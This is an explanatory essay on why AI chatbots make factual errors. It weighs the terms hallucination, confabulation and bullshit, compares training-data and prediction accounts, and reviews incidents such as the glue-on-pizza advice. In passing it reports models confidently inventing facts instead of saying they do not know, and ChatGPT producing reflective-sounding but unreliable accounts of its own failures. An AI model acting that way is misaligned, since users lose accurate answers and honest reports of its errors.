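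All 21 participants saw ChatGPT as an agent that passes requests to Expedia and brings back the results. Nine saw Gemini the same way, while four saw it as only an interface to Google. Another four treated Gemini and Google as one thing, and four thought Gemini did most of the work itself with some help from Google. Participants had noticed Expedia's logo in ChatGPT. Gemini displayed a logo for Google's hotel service, but most participants overlooked it or took it for part of Google.

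Wang and colleagues consider all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate. They studied privacy and did not ask about errors, but these pictures might affect where people look for a cause. If ChatGPT recommends a hotel that has closed, someone who sees it as a messenger has good reason to suspect Expedia's listings and is less likely to suspect that the model changed correct information.

Booking a hotel obviously requires some outside service, so the drawings don't show where the same people think an answer about history or medicine comes from. One participant guessed that Gemini got its hotel options from "the database that Google has", which is a reasonable guess for hotels and close to the most popular answer in the Searchlight poll.

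## The view that the model hallucinates, confabulates or bullshits

Some of the Finnish students said that the model had hallucinated. This explanation compares the chatbot to a person who sees things that aren't there, whereas blaming the prompt or the search points to a step in producing the answer. Other people prefer to compare the chatbot to a patient with gaps in memory or to someone bluffing, and some philosophers want to drop all such comparisons.

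### How "hallucination" became an explanation

In computer vision around 2000, "hallucinating" a face meant deliberately inventing plausible detail for a blurred photograph. Researchers working on automatic summaries later used the word for a fault, when a summary contained material that was not in the original article. A reader could check for this by comparing the summary with the article.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 broadened the meaning of "hallucination" further. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) point out in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that the company defined hallucinating as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". The report cited a 2020 paper by Maynez and colleagues on summaries alongside the TruthfulQA paper on popular misconceptions, so the word covered unfaithful summaries, repeated myths and nonsense. OpenAI acknowledged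 in a footnote that the word might give people wrong ideas about how the model learns, but kept using it.

Newspapers took up the word "hallucinate" after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the New York Times published an article called "When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate", and a follow-up said that experts used this term for the behaviour. By August 2025, half of the Americans in the Searchlight poll knew that the word meant making things up.

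If a hallucination is a fluent false statement, then saying that a chatbot was wrong "because it hallucinated" only restates the error. A real explanation would also help to predict which answers will be wrong. Knowing only that chatbots hallucinate doesn't help with this, whereas Kalai and colleagues' theorems give a reason to doubt a chatbot's answer about a stranger's birthday more than its answer about the capital of France.

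"Hallucination" sounds like an explanation because human hallucinations have causes, such as fever, drugs or illness. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* warns that metaphors are seductive because they "create an impression of understanding". A model produces its false answers in the same way as its true ones, whereas a person who hallucinates is usually having an unusual episode. The metaphor could therefore mislead users about what to do, because they might assume that the chatbot's trouble will pass.

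The word is still useful as a warning that a detailed, confident answer may have no basis, and that people can't tell this from the answer itself. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people assess chatbot answers over three rounds, found that mistakes become harder to spot as the text comes to resemble understanding. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), researchers showed people an example of a hallucination, and a few participants apparently learned only then that such things happen. One of them, perhaps overreacting to a real risk, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

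### The case for "confabulation"

Some people with memory disorders fill gaps in their memory with invented events that they believe happened. Psychologists call this confabulation. Benj Edwards, a technology journalist at Ars Technica, proposed the word for chatbot errors in 2023. He accepted that it was also imperfect but thought it captured "a creative gap-filling principle at work". The psychologist Gregg Henriques made a similar proposal in 2024, stressing that confabulation involves no intention to deceive.

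"Confabulation" describes many errors better than "hallucination" does. DeepSeek's three birthdays for Adam Kalai look much like gap-filling, since the prompt called for a date and the model supplied plausible ones. So do the references to *Polyarchy* with changing years of publication. Unlike "hallucination", the word also suggests part of an explanation, because it implies that something is missing. If so, errors should be more common on obscure subjects, and researchers have found that they are. One of the engineering students in Abu Dhabi gave the same explanation without using the word, writing that models fill in gaps by guessing.

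But models make many errors even when they have the correct information. Models sometimes confused similar scientists even though they had the facts to tell them apart. A model can also misreport an article that is in its prompt. Edwards describes ChatGPT as reaching for information that "is not present in its data set". That is wrong for many of the strongest models' errors, since Calderon and colleagues found that these models often store facts they fail to produce.

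Another difference is that people who confabulate may defend their story against counterarguments, while chatbots can give way at once, as the model that Pütz and Esposito asked about 9791 did.

### The case for "bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech made without concern for whether it is true. A bullshitter hides this indifference, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to lead people away from it. A student who bluffs through an essay on a book he hasn't read is a typical bullshitter, even though some of his claims may well be correct.

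The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in a 2024 paper and restated it for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth's eyesight is normally reliable, and it fails when he sees the dagger. They argue that ChatGPT is working as usual when it makes false statements, because it is designed only to produce humanlike text, and that it is therefore bullshitting even when its statements are true.

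Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Soft bullshit is text produced without concern for the truth and without any intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, whereas hard bullshit requires that intention. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, since something with no intentions can't intend to be truthful. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, if its design to pass for an ordinary conversation partner counts as an intention, but they admit that this depends on disputed views about the mind.

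Some critics also want to replace the word "hallucination" for practical reasons. They think it makes people misunderstand the technology and see chatbots as human, and that it can shift blame away from the people who make or use chatbots.

"Bullshit" has an advantage over "hallucination" and "confabulation" because it correctly implies that true and false answers come from the same process. But if every answer is bullshit, the word can't explain what distinguishes the wrong ones. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* has the same problem. It prefers "hallucination" because a hallucinating person believes what they see, whereas a bullshitter doesn't believe what they say. It then argues that everything a language model produces is a hallucination, most of which happens to be true. If so, calling an answer a hallucination doesn't help a user predict whether it will be true.

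### Do models carry information about truth?

Hicks and colleagues doubt that a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation of the world. This part of their case is testable, because if a model had no information about which of its answers were true, the probabilities it gave them would be unrelated to their accuracy. But GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, meaning that the answers it gave higher probabilities were more often right.

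Kalai and colleagues' experiment with repeated answers supports the same conclusion. Their models abstained when two answers to the same question disagreed. This check removed right and wrong answers at very different rates, which are shown below and calculated from the published scores. If agreement were unrelated to truth, the rates would have been the same.

| Model | Reduction in right answers | Reduction in wrong answers |
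|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 27% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 33% |

This information is patchy. Hu and colleagues found that signs of uncertainty were almost useless for spotting a small Llama model's errors about similar scientists. But some information is there, so it is wrong to describe the outputs as unconnected with truth.

Defenders of the bullshit thesis can reply that a model may have information about the truth without caring about it, just as Frankfurt's bullshitter may know what is true. Hicks and colleagues accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. They expect this of ChatGPT because people write more true sentences than false ones, and a program that imitates them will pick up many truths. Defenders can therefore treat calibration as a by-product of good imitation.

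This reply saves the thesis but weakens it. If "caring" means having a conscious concern, a chatbot with no such concern would be a bullshitter even if it never made a mistake. "Bullshit" would then describe what a chatbot is without explaining any of its errors. If "caring" means that the output depends on whether it is true, then indifference comes in degrees, and training can reduce it by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones, which pretraining does not do. On AA-Omniscience, the cautious Gemini 4 models rarely guessed when they didn't know the answer, while Claude Fable 5.2 guessed more than half the time. In this sense, "bullshit" fits Claude's guesses much better than Gemini's refusals.

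### The case against all three words

Pantsar and Fabry think it is a mistake to search for a better mental metaphor. They start from Lakoff and Johnson, who describe a metaphor as a way of using something familiar to understand something less familiar. Pantsar and Fabry argue that a metaphor fails if the two things are too different, if nobody can work out which of their features match, or if the familiar thing is unclear.

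Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious experiences. They also belong to perception, whereas writing a sentence is an action, so a chatbot does nothing that obviously corresponds to seeing something that isn't there. Pantsar and Fabry also cite Østergaard and Nielbo, who object that the word stigmatises people with mental illness.

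The meaning of "confabulation" is just as disputed. Limiting the term to false memories makes it clearer, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also seem to confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and as far as anyone knows, a chatbot doesn't try to make sense of its life.

Pantsar and Fabry object to calling ChatGPT's output soft bullshit, on the grounds that ChatGPT has no agenda to be open or secretive about. Their case against calling it hard bullshit is more persuasive. Hicks and colleagues show at most that people can describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions, not that it has any. If the developers are the ones who intend to deceive, the claim is about their motives rather than the chatbot's mistakes, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that the developers set out to deceive users about what ChatGPT is for.

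They propose ordinary words instead, such as "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong". They also distinguish these mistakes from bugs, in which software fails to run as its programmers intended. In their view, a false answer usually occurs when the software is running as designed but the subject doesn't fit the general patterns in its training text. This explains the error without a metaphor and is close to Kalai and Vempala's account of arbitrary facts.

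Some of their requirements seem too strict. They count "life is hell" as a failed metaphor because religions disagree about hell, but everybody understands a person who says it. They anticipate a similar objection, that ordinary speakers mean something simpler by "hallucination" than philosophers do, and answer that people disagree about ordinary concepts too, including pain and lying. That is true, but the poll result suggests that about half of Americans already understand the word well enough for everyday purposes.

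"Wrong" also doesn't convey that something was made up, as "hallucination" does. An answer that gives last year's tax rate and one that cites a nonexistent court case are both wrong, but only the court case is made up. "Invented" or "unsupported" would keep this distinction without suggesting a disturbed mind.

Pantsar and Fabry worry mainly that some people will not realise these words are metaphors. People might well believe that a chatbot has beliefs, perceptions or feelings, whereas few think a thermostat really wants the room to be warm. The version of the paper published in *Synthese* in 2026 makes the same general argument, but its abstract no longer lists confabulating among the most popular metaphors, only hallucinating and bullshitting. Pantsar and Fabry did not test how readers understand any of these words.

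### "It lacks human intelligence"

Another of the Finnish students' explanations was that the system lacks human intelligence. Like the claim that it hallucinates, this explanation compares the chatbot with a person, but it attributes the error to the lack of a mind rather than to a mind that has gone wrong.

Shao (2025) gives an expert version of this view in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, arguing that AI hallucinations differ from human misinformation because the system has no intention to deceive and lacks the awareness to recognise a falsehood. Researchers usually trace human misinformation to biased thinking, motivated reasoning or deliberate deception, whereas Shao traces AI errors to weaknesses in the training data, the training process and the checks on the output. These weaknesses cause a false answer when they line up like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese.

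The distinction matters in practice because many remedies for misinformation, such as reminding people to think about accuracy before they share a story, are based on the assumption that a person with beliefs or motives is behind the message. A chatbot has no motives to discredit. Shao suggests that readers may be less likely to challenge a false statement with no identifiable author, though this still needs testing.

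Shao's opening example shows that model hallucination is not always clearly distinct from human misinformation. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system repeated a falsehood that a person had written as a joke, as a gullible reader could have done, so this error resembles human misinformation more than an invented birthday does.

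A lack of intelligence, like bullshit, is a weak general explanation of errors because it applies equally to correct answers. A chatbot that gets a birthday wrong is no more intelligent when it gets the capital of France right. People also make plenty of mistakes, and in Koopman and Zuccon's comparison they accepted more psychological myths than the models did.

The explanation is more useful when it names a particular ability. Most people know that they don't know a stranger's birthday and will say so, but the chatbots in Kalai and colleagues' tests often didn't. Saying that a model "doesn't reliably recognise what it doesn't know" still compares it with people, but researchers can measure this ability and developers can try to improve it.

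### How people react when they imagine a mind

For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 people about meaningless and unpredictable replies they had received from ChatGPT 3.5. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models saw the replies as errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own.

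The replies also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT, which had seemed soothing and polite. Some now saw it as an obscure "alien", and others as a humanlike being that might be hostile to humanity. Rapp and colleagues think these unsettling feelings may reveal an underlying fear of AI. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* offers a simpler interpretation, that novices were disturbed because they didn't understand the system well enough to make sense of such a reply, while experienced users could call it a malfunction and carry on.

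Twenty interviews can't show how common these reactions are, and the experienced participants probably differed from the novices in other ways too. The study is also about nonsense output, though it calls the replies "nonsensical hallucinations". A novice who gets a fluent but false birthday will usually notice nothing wrong, so they have no reason to feel uneasy.

Comparing a chatbot to a person can also make errors seem more normal. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss. A few used the comparison to put the risk in perspective, and one wrote that "it can make mistakes like a human". This is a reasonable reminder to check, but it may lead people to expect human kinds of mistakes and not errors such as invented references, which people rarely make when they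 know a subject well enough to write fluently about it.

Some people also expect a chatbot to learn from its mistakes as a person would. In the apology study by Ashktorab and colleagues, about 14% of the comments on the invented article expressed a belief that the AI could improve over time. Later versions may well improve, but correcting a chatbot during a conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

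Others ask the chatbot to explain its own errors. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes a mother whose son had become manic and delusional while talking to ChatGPT. She asked it to "self-report what went wrong", and it produced long, reflective-sounding answers about how it had failed him. EPIC argues that such answers only imitate the language of error analysis, and Erdal makes a similar argument about apologies. The answers may still identify a real cause, because a model can often analyse a transcript in its input.

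Apologies still seem to keep people using ChatGPT. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* analysed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates sent between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted a student's return the following week better than any kind of completed task did. The researchers think students valued having a failed exchange put right. But the students who complained, and so received apologies, may already have been the most committed users.

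### Does the label itself matter?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge the same wrong answer differently when it is labelled, for example, a "hallucination", "bullshit" or a "false statement". Researchers have run experiments on broader differences in how people describe AI.

In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos that presented language models in one of these three ways. The companion videos led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, a result reflected in the title of a later paper, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). But the companion and machine videos differed in much more than a word or two.

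Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, isolated the wording more carefully. They took seven or eight pages of published articles about language models or recommendation systems and wrote two versions with the same content. For example, one version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The main analysis covers 815 responses from Americans, including 97 from people who read a separate set of articles on the dangers of AI.

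The humanlike wording had little or no effect on people's views. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The result is therefore positive evidence that any immediate effect is small. The articles on AI's dangers changed people's views substantially, which shows that the questions could detect a change. Those articles also led people to describe a chatbot in more humanlike language.

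One group of questions was about blame for harm. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility. These questions are closely related to the worry that humanlike words shift blame onto the machine. Reading such words once did not noticeably shift blame in this way.

The participants had probably been reading about AI that "thinks" and "hallucinates" for years before the experiment, so one more text may have had little further effect on their opinions. Hou and colleagues also leave open the possibility that such language changes opinions gradually. Still, if rewriting several pages barely changes people's general opinions of AI, replacing the single word "hallucination" is unlikely to change them much. Replacing the word could have more effect on a narrower decision,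 such as whether to check the chatbot's next answer, but this experiment did not measure that.

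## Whether data and prediction are rival explanations

Training data and the prediction of likely text both explain the chatbot errors that researchers understand best, although multiple-choice questions about these errors make people choose between them. For example, a chatbot invents a stranger's birthday because it hasn't learned the real date and because it can write dates that it never read. The error would not occur if either condition were absent.

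### One cause with two parts

Kalai and colleagues describe two imaginary models that never make this error. The first only reproduces random passages from its training text, so it makes no false statements if that text is true, even if many birthdays are missing from it. The second perfectly matches an unlimited supply of true text, so it makes no false statements either, although it can write about anyone. Real models write sentences that aren't in their training text, and they learn to do so from incomplete text.

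The singleton bound has the same two parts. A singleton rate of 20% gives a perfectly calibrated model a minimum hallucination rate of about 20%. This minimum would fall to zero if every fact in the text appeared at least twice, or if the model were miscalibrated by 20 percentage points. Since either change removes the whole minimum, nobody can attribute, say, 70% of it to the data and 30% to the learning. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise states that simple statistics of the training data can predict a model's hallucination rate if the model is well calibrated.

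In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested both parts with controlled experiments. Models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. The researchers also made models deliberately miscalibrated by giving selected training examples extra weight, which moved probability towards statements the models were already confident about. This reduced hallucination further, by up to 40%, without making the models less accurate. Because the change in calibration came from a change in the training data, it is even harder to treat the two as separate causes. Miao and Kearns also warn that too much repetition could make a model worse at combining what it has learned. A model needs to generalise to write true sentences that nobody has written before, but generalising also leads it to produce false birthdays.

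Sometimes the two accounts describe different stages of the same error. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that included details such as "technology entrepreneur" and "photo artist" and whose correct answer was Elon Ganor. The model gave far more probability to Elon Musk. Its training text often pairs such business details with famous names, and training turned these pairings into associations inside the model that raised the probability of "Musk". People who blame the text and people who blame the model's associations are both describing parts of this process. This is only one example, though, and Hu and colleagues' results count against a general preference for famous names.

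Even errors that look like bad reasoning may depend on the training text. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may answer questions like the car wash one correctly if its training text often contained both cues together, because it could then learn which one matters. But intermediate reasoning can prevent such errors without new training text, as it did for Claude and DeepSeek on many of the questions about scientists.

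Researchers also differ on which causes of error belong to the data and which to the model. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides the causes of hallucination into prompts and the model, and counts the training data's distribution as part of the model. Šekrst lists training data and architecture as separate causes. Pope and Tedre counted too little training time as a training-data explanation, although training can be too short even when the text is excellent. Two studies could therefore classify the same student's answer differently, one as "data" and the other as "model".

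### What to compare the error with

The question "Why did the chatbot get it wrong?" doesn't specify what to compare the error with. At least four comparisons make sense when a chatbot gets Kalai's birthday wrong.

| Question | What differs between the cases | Where to look for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it get Kalai's birthday wrong but Einstein's right? | How often the text gives the date | Training data |
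| Why did this model fail when another succeeded? | Size, training or intermediate reasoning | The model |
| Why did it give a date and not "I don't know"? | Whether the model abstains when it lacks a fact | Post-training and the tests developers use |
| Why did it answer 3 July and not 15 June? | Which tokens the random draw picked | Sampling |

Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in so many places. Prediction alone can't explain why a model does worse on Kalai's birthday, since it produces both dates by predicting likely text. Missing data also can't fully explain why the model gave a date for Kalai, because a model with the same gap could have abstained. A student who answers "the data" and one who answers "it just predicts words" may both be right, the first about why the model gets Kalai's birthday wrong but not Einstein's,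 and the second about why it gave a date instead of abstaining.

The data and prediction accounts are rivals when they give different answers to the same question. If a model confuses two similar scientists, it may never have learned the fact that separates them, or it may have learned the fact but followed a stronger association. When Hu and colleagues asked about the facts separately, the results favoured the second explanation for many errors.

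Some errors fit neither account well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a message when no known method could do so in a reasonable time. Neither better training text nor a different way of producing sentences would help. The user only needs an explanation of why the model didn't admit that it couldn't decrypt the message.

Researchers could avoid some of this confusion by stating the comparison in the question. Asking "Why might a chatbot get your neighbour's birthday wrong but Einstein's right?" would test whether people understand the role of the data. Researchers would need a separate question to test whether people understand why a chatbot might give a date when it hasn't learned the right one.

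### An early test of datasets against models

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, published before ChatGPT's release, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether the datasets or the models were to blame for hallucinations. They studied chat systems that receive a short passage of background information and are supposed to base their replies on it. These systems learned from conversations written by paid online workers. Two linguists checked about 200 of the workers' replies from each of three datasets and counted a reply as hallucinated if any part of it went beyond the passage, even if that part was true.

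More than 60% of the workers' replies failed this test. The researchers then trained three models on each collection, and the linguists checked the models' replies in the same way.

| Collection | Workers | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

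Dziri and colleagues concluded that most of the models amplified the hallucination in their data, and that hallucination came from both the data and the models. Each figure is based on about 200 replies, however, so a gap of less than about nine percentage points could be chance. Only GPT-2's increases and DoHA's increase on TopicalChat are larger than that, so the evidence that models amplify hallucination comes mainly from GPT-2.

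The comparison between GPT-2 and CTRL is better evidence that the model matters. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added control codes that steer it towards the passage. On Wizard of Wikipedia, its hallucination rate was less than half of GPT-2's, although both learned from the same conversations. But 42% of CTRL's replies didn't follow the conversation, mostly because they copied large parts of the passage. CTRL is a little like Kalai and colleagues' imaginary model that only reproduces its text, which avoids falsehoods but isn't very useful.

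The evidence that the data causes errors is weaker, because Dziri and colleagues did not test whether the same models made fewer errors when trained on cleaned-up conversations. They also suggested several reasons why models might do worse than their data, such as random sampling or early wrong words leading to more wrong words, but left these for later research to test.

The figure of more than 60% counts more than false statements, since about half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A worker who added that they loved the film under discussion would have hallucinated by this definition. A model trained on such replies learns to chat like a person, which is a different problem from learning false facts.

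Later studies tested the two factors more directly. Kandpal and colleagues deleted text from the training data and showed that missing text causes errors, and Kalai and colleagues proved that error-free training text doesn't prevent them. Dziri and colleagues were therefore right to blame both factors, although their experiment couldn't show how the two combine.

### Four failures traced to their causes

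In May 2024, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results advised people to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's post *AI Overviews* traces this advice to sarcastic or trolling content on discussion forums. The product searches the web and uses a language model to present the results, so the joke reached the model through its input. Someone who blames "rubbish on the internet" is right about where the advice came from, but training the model on cleaner text would not have removed the joke from the search results. Google instead limited the use of satire and user-written content, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of question.

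Google argues that these summaries generally don't "hallucinate" as other products do, and that they usually fail because they misinterpret the question or the page, or because there is little good information to find. The company had an obvious interest in making this distinction, and the model was still partly responsible for the error. The failed search is the best explanation of why this answer contained glue, but the system also presented the joke it found as advice, which most human readers would not have done. The model's poor handling of sarcasm helps explain that mistake.

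Google's post also covers the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had written seriously about this, but the search found a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Here a gap in the web's text had much the same effect as a gap in the training text, because the system used the nearest match it had. Such answers took time to correct, and in June Fortune (2024) reported that the glue advice still sometimes appeared.

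ChatGPT's burst of gibberish on 20 February 2024 had a different cause. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a change meant to improve the product introduced a bug into the step that chooses tokens. The low-level programs that run the model's calculations gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics chips. The model therefore chose slightly wrong numbers, and since each number stands for a token, the sentences made no sense.

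Neither the training text nor the general method of predicting likely words had changed since the day before, so neither can explain why ChatGPT behaved differently that day. Only OpenAI could examine the fault, but its timeline is consistent with this. The company reported that it had identified the problem seven minutes after it began investigating, and that ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours later. That is too little time to collect new training text and retrain a large model. Claude's stray Thai and Chinese characters in 2025 were a similar case.

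Letter counting involves how the software splits text into tokens. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and other chatbots gave answers as high as seven. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as four tokens, D/EEP/SEE/K, so to count correctly it must have learned which letters each token contains.

Tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the only D in "DEEPSEEK" is a token on its own. The model still has to recognize that the other three tokens contain no D and then give the total. DeepSeek-R1 gets the answer right by spelling the word out first. Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is a better model for this task, assuming that the two models had similar training data. They allow that the question's unfamiliarity may also contribute, since few people write about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". But R1's success makes a simple lack of data an unlikely explanation. Saying that a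 model predicts likely words doesn't explain the difference either, since R1 does that too. R1 succeeds because the letters it has already written become part of its input.

Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out why it invents answers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of internal signals leads it to reply that it lacks information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other signals that switch this refusal off. The unknown name Michael Batkin does not, so the model declines to name his sport.

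The researchers tested this explanation by activating the signals for a known answer, and the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper by other people. When they suppressed the known-name signals enough, it declined to answer.

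Data and prediction both contribute to this error. The training text mentions Karpathy often enough for the model to recognise the name, but the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. Its tendency to produce likely text explains why it named a paper in the right field. It gave a title at all because the misfiring signal responded to his name instead of to the particular fact the user asked about.

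If the known-name signal is responsible, the model should often decline to answer about strangers and invent more about people whose names it recognises but whose details it lacks. The simple data-centred account instead predicts the most inventions about complete strangers, because it expects inventions to become more common as people become more obscure. Adam Kalai may be someone whose name the model recognises but whose details it lacks, since he is a published scientist whose birthday appears on few pages. But DeepSeek-V3 invented those birthdays, and Anthropic studied only Claude. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it may have missed other causes.

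### The limits of learning from a tiny model

Too little data or training is the right explanation for the random characters that Pope and Tedre's miniature models produce at first, but students could easily draw the wrong conclusion about ChatGPT from it. More text and training replace the random characters with sentences that look like statements of fact, some of which are false. A model has to become fluent before it can invent anything plausible. Kalai and Vempala point out that hallucination was not a major problem for the old trigram models, because they mostly produced gibberish. Lin and colleagues found that larger models can even repeat more popular myths.

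Longer training doesn't always help a small model either. Šekrst notes that a model that fits a small text too closely may produce nonsense when it is given unfamiliar input. A student who sees this could reasonably blame too much training.

The classroom models also lack several parts that fail in commercial chatbots. They don't search the web, so they can't repeat a joke from a search result. They have had no post-training to make them decline questions, so a familiar name can't switch off a refusal. The smallest one reads text one character at a time, so it doesn't have to work out which letters a longer token contains. A student who concludes from such a model that language models don't search the web is right about that model, but may then reject the best explanation of the glue advice.

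The same tool could probably show a model making up facts as well as producing nonsense, because students can train it on text they write themselves. A class could train a model on several thousand short sentences, each giving the birthday of an imaginary person, and then ask it to complete the same sentence for someone who isn't in the text. These repetitive sentences should be easy to learn, so the model would probably give a plausible date, which would almost certainly be wrong. Training for longer on the same text would not correct the date, but adding the missing birthday to the text several times probably would, for that person only.

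## Whether a better explanation leads to better trust and checking

People can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing why, and neither kind of knowledge guarantees that they will check an answer. For example, a student who understands why a language model invents birthdays may still copy an invented one into an email. The usual goal of explaining errors is appropriate trust, which means relying on a chatbot where it is reliable and checking it where it isn't. General suspicion doesn't achieve this, because someone who doubts every answer also rejects the correct ones.

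### What an explanation could add

Nobody has time to check everything. A check is worth making when

(chance that the answer is wrong) × (cost of acting on a wrong answer) > cost of the check.

If a check takes two minutes and a wrong answer would waste an hour, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 1 in 30, assuming the check always finds the error. People can usually estimate these two times, but they know much less about the chance of an error, because wrong answers look like right ones. A good explanation could help them recognize which answers are more likely to be wrong.

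The best argument for teaching people why chatbots make mistakes is that it can help them choose which answers to check. To use invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and she has time to check 20. If she picks 20 at random, she will find two errors on average. If she knows that models do worse on obscure facts, she can check the answers to her 20 most obscure questions instead. If six of the errors are among those, she will find six with the same effort.

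The same knowledge could also mislead her, because it gives her a reason not to check familiar subjects, where the other four errors occur. An explanation based only on missing data would leave her unprepared for errors like those of Hu and colleagues' models, which failed the car wash question and confused scientists whose details they had.

Advice about where chatbots fail also goes out of date. For an experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked for hard questions in a public collection in which users compare the answers of two models. They looked for questions where users had rated both answers as bad, but current models could answer most of them correctly. They used one question from the collection and wrote the other five themselves.

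### Knowing about mistakes and trusting anyway

Most Americans already know that chatbots make mistakes. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Users and non-users were about equally aware of this.

Awareness of mistakes doesn't rule out trust. People who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with people who didn't know it. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) They may have learned which tasks it does well, which would make their trust appropriate, or they may just have got used to the mistakes. Trust was much more closely related to finding generative AI useful than to familiarity. People who found it very or extremely useful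 had about 21 times the odds of trusting it, compared with people who didn't find it useful. If people trust a chatbot mainly because it is useful, learning why it errs may not change their trust much.

About 75% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they check AI results at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. These figures are probably too high as a measure of fact-checking, because people were describing their own behaviour and had just answered questions about how often AI gets things wrong. Some also counted reading the text through for grammar, tone or relevance as checking. Only a quarter mentioned comparing the results with other sources.

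Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This catches nonsense output and absurd advice, but not a wrong date of birth that looks plausible. Kelley and colleagues also warn that people who wait for something suspicious before checking may miss the errors hardest to detect.

People gave several reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks, where checking may well be more trouble than an error. Others wanted to save time, including one who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". A third group trusted the results, some because they believed the system draws on the entire internet. A better explanation of errors would most obviously help people with this mistaken belief. It may not help people in a hurry, who may already understand how chatbots work. Kelley and colleagues don't report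 how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell how many would have reason to change their habits.

Some respondents checked at first but stopped because the answers were usually right. This is sensible up to a point, but it takes many checks to establish that errors are rare. A chatbot that gets 14% of answers wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Even a long run of correct answers about cooking is weak evidence of how well the same chatbot will do with medical references.

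### Warnings and advice

Many chatbots display a short warning that they can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues had respondents mark words in sample messages as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got about four positive marks for every negative one, while "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5. Respondents also liked reading that AI is constantly improving and that they can report errors. They especially disliked reading that it gives inconsistent results.

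Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell people how to check. Telling people how to check is good advice, but the survey measured only which words people like. An unpopular warning could still make people check, and people may enjoy reading that a system learned from "huge amounts of training data" and then trust it more than they should. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which sells AI products and would presumably prefer cheerful messages to warnings. The other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute.

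Some evidence suggests that warnings can help. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested how a warning affects people's judgements of answers containing different amounts of invented material. Kelley and colleagues list this experiment among several attempts to help people check answers, and report that these attempts have often improved measures such as how many errors people find.

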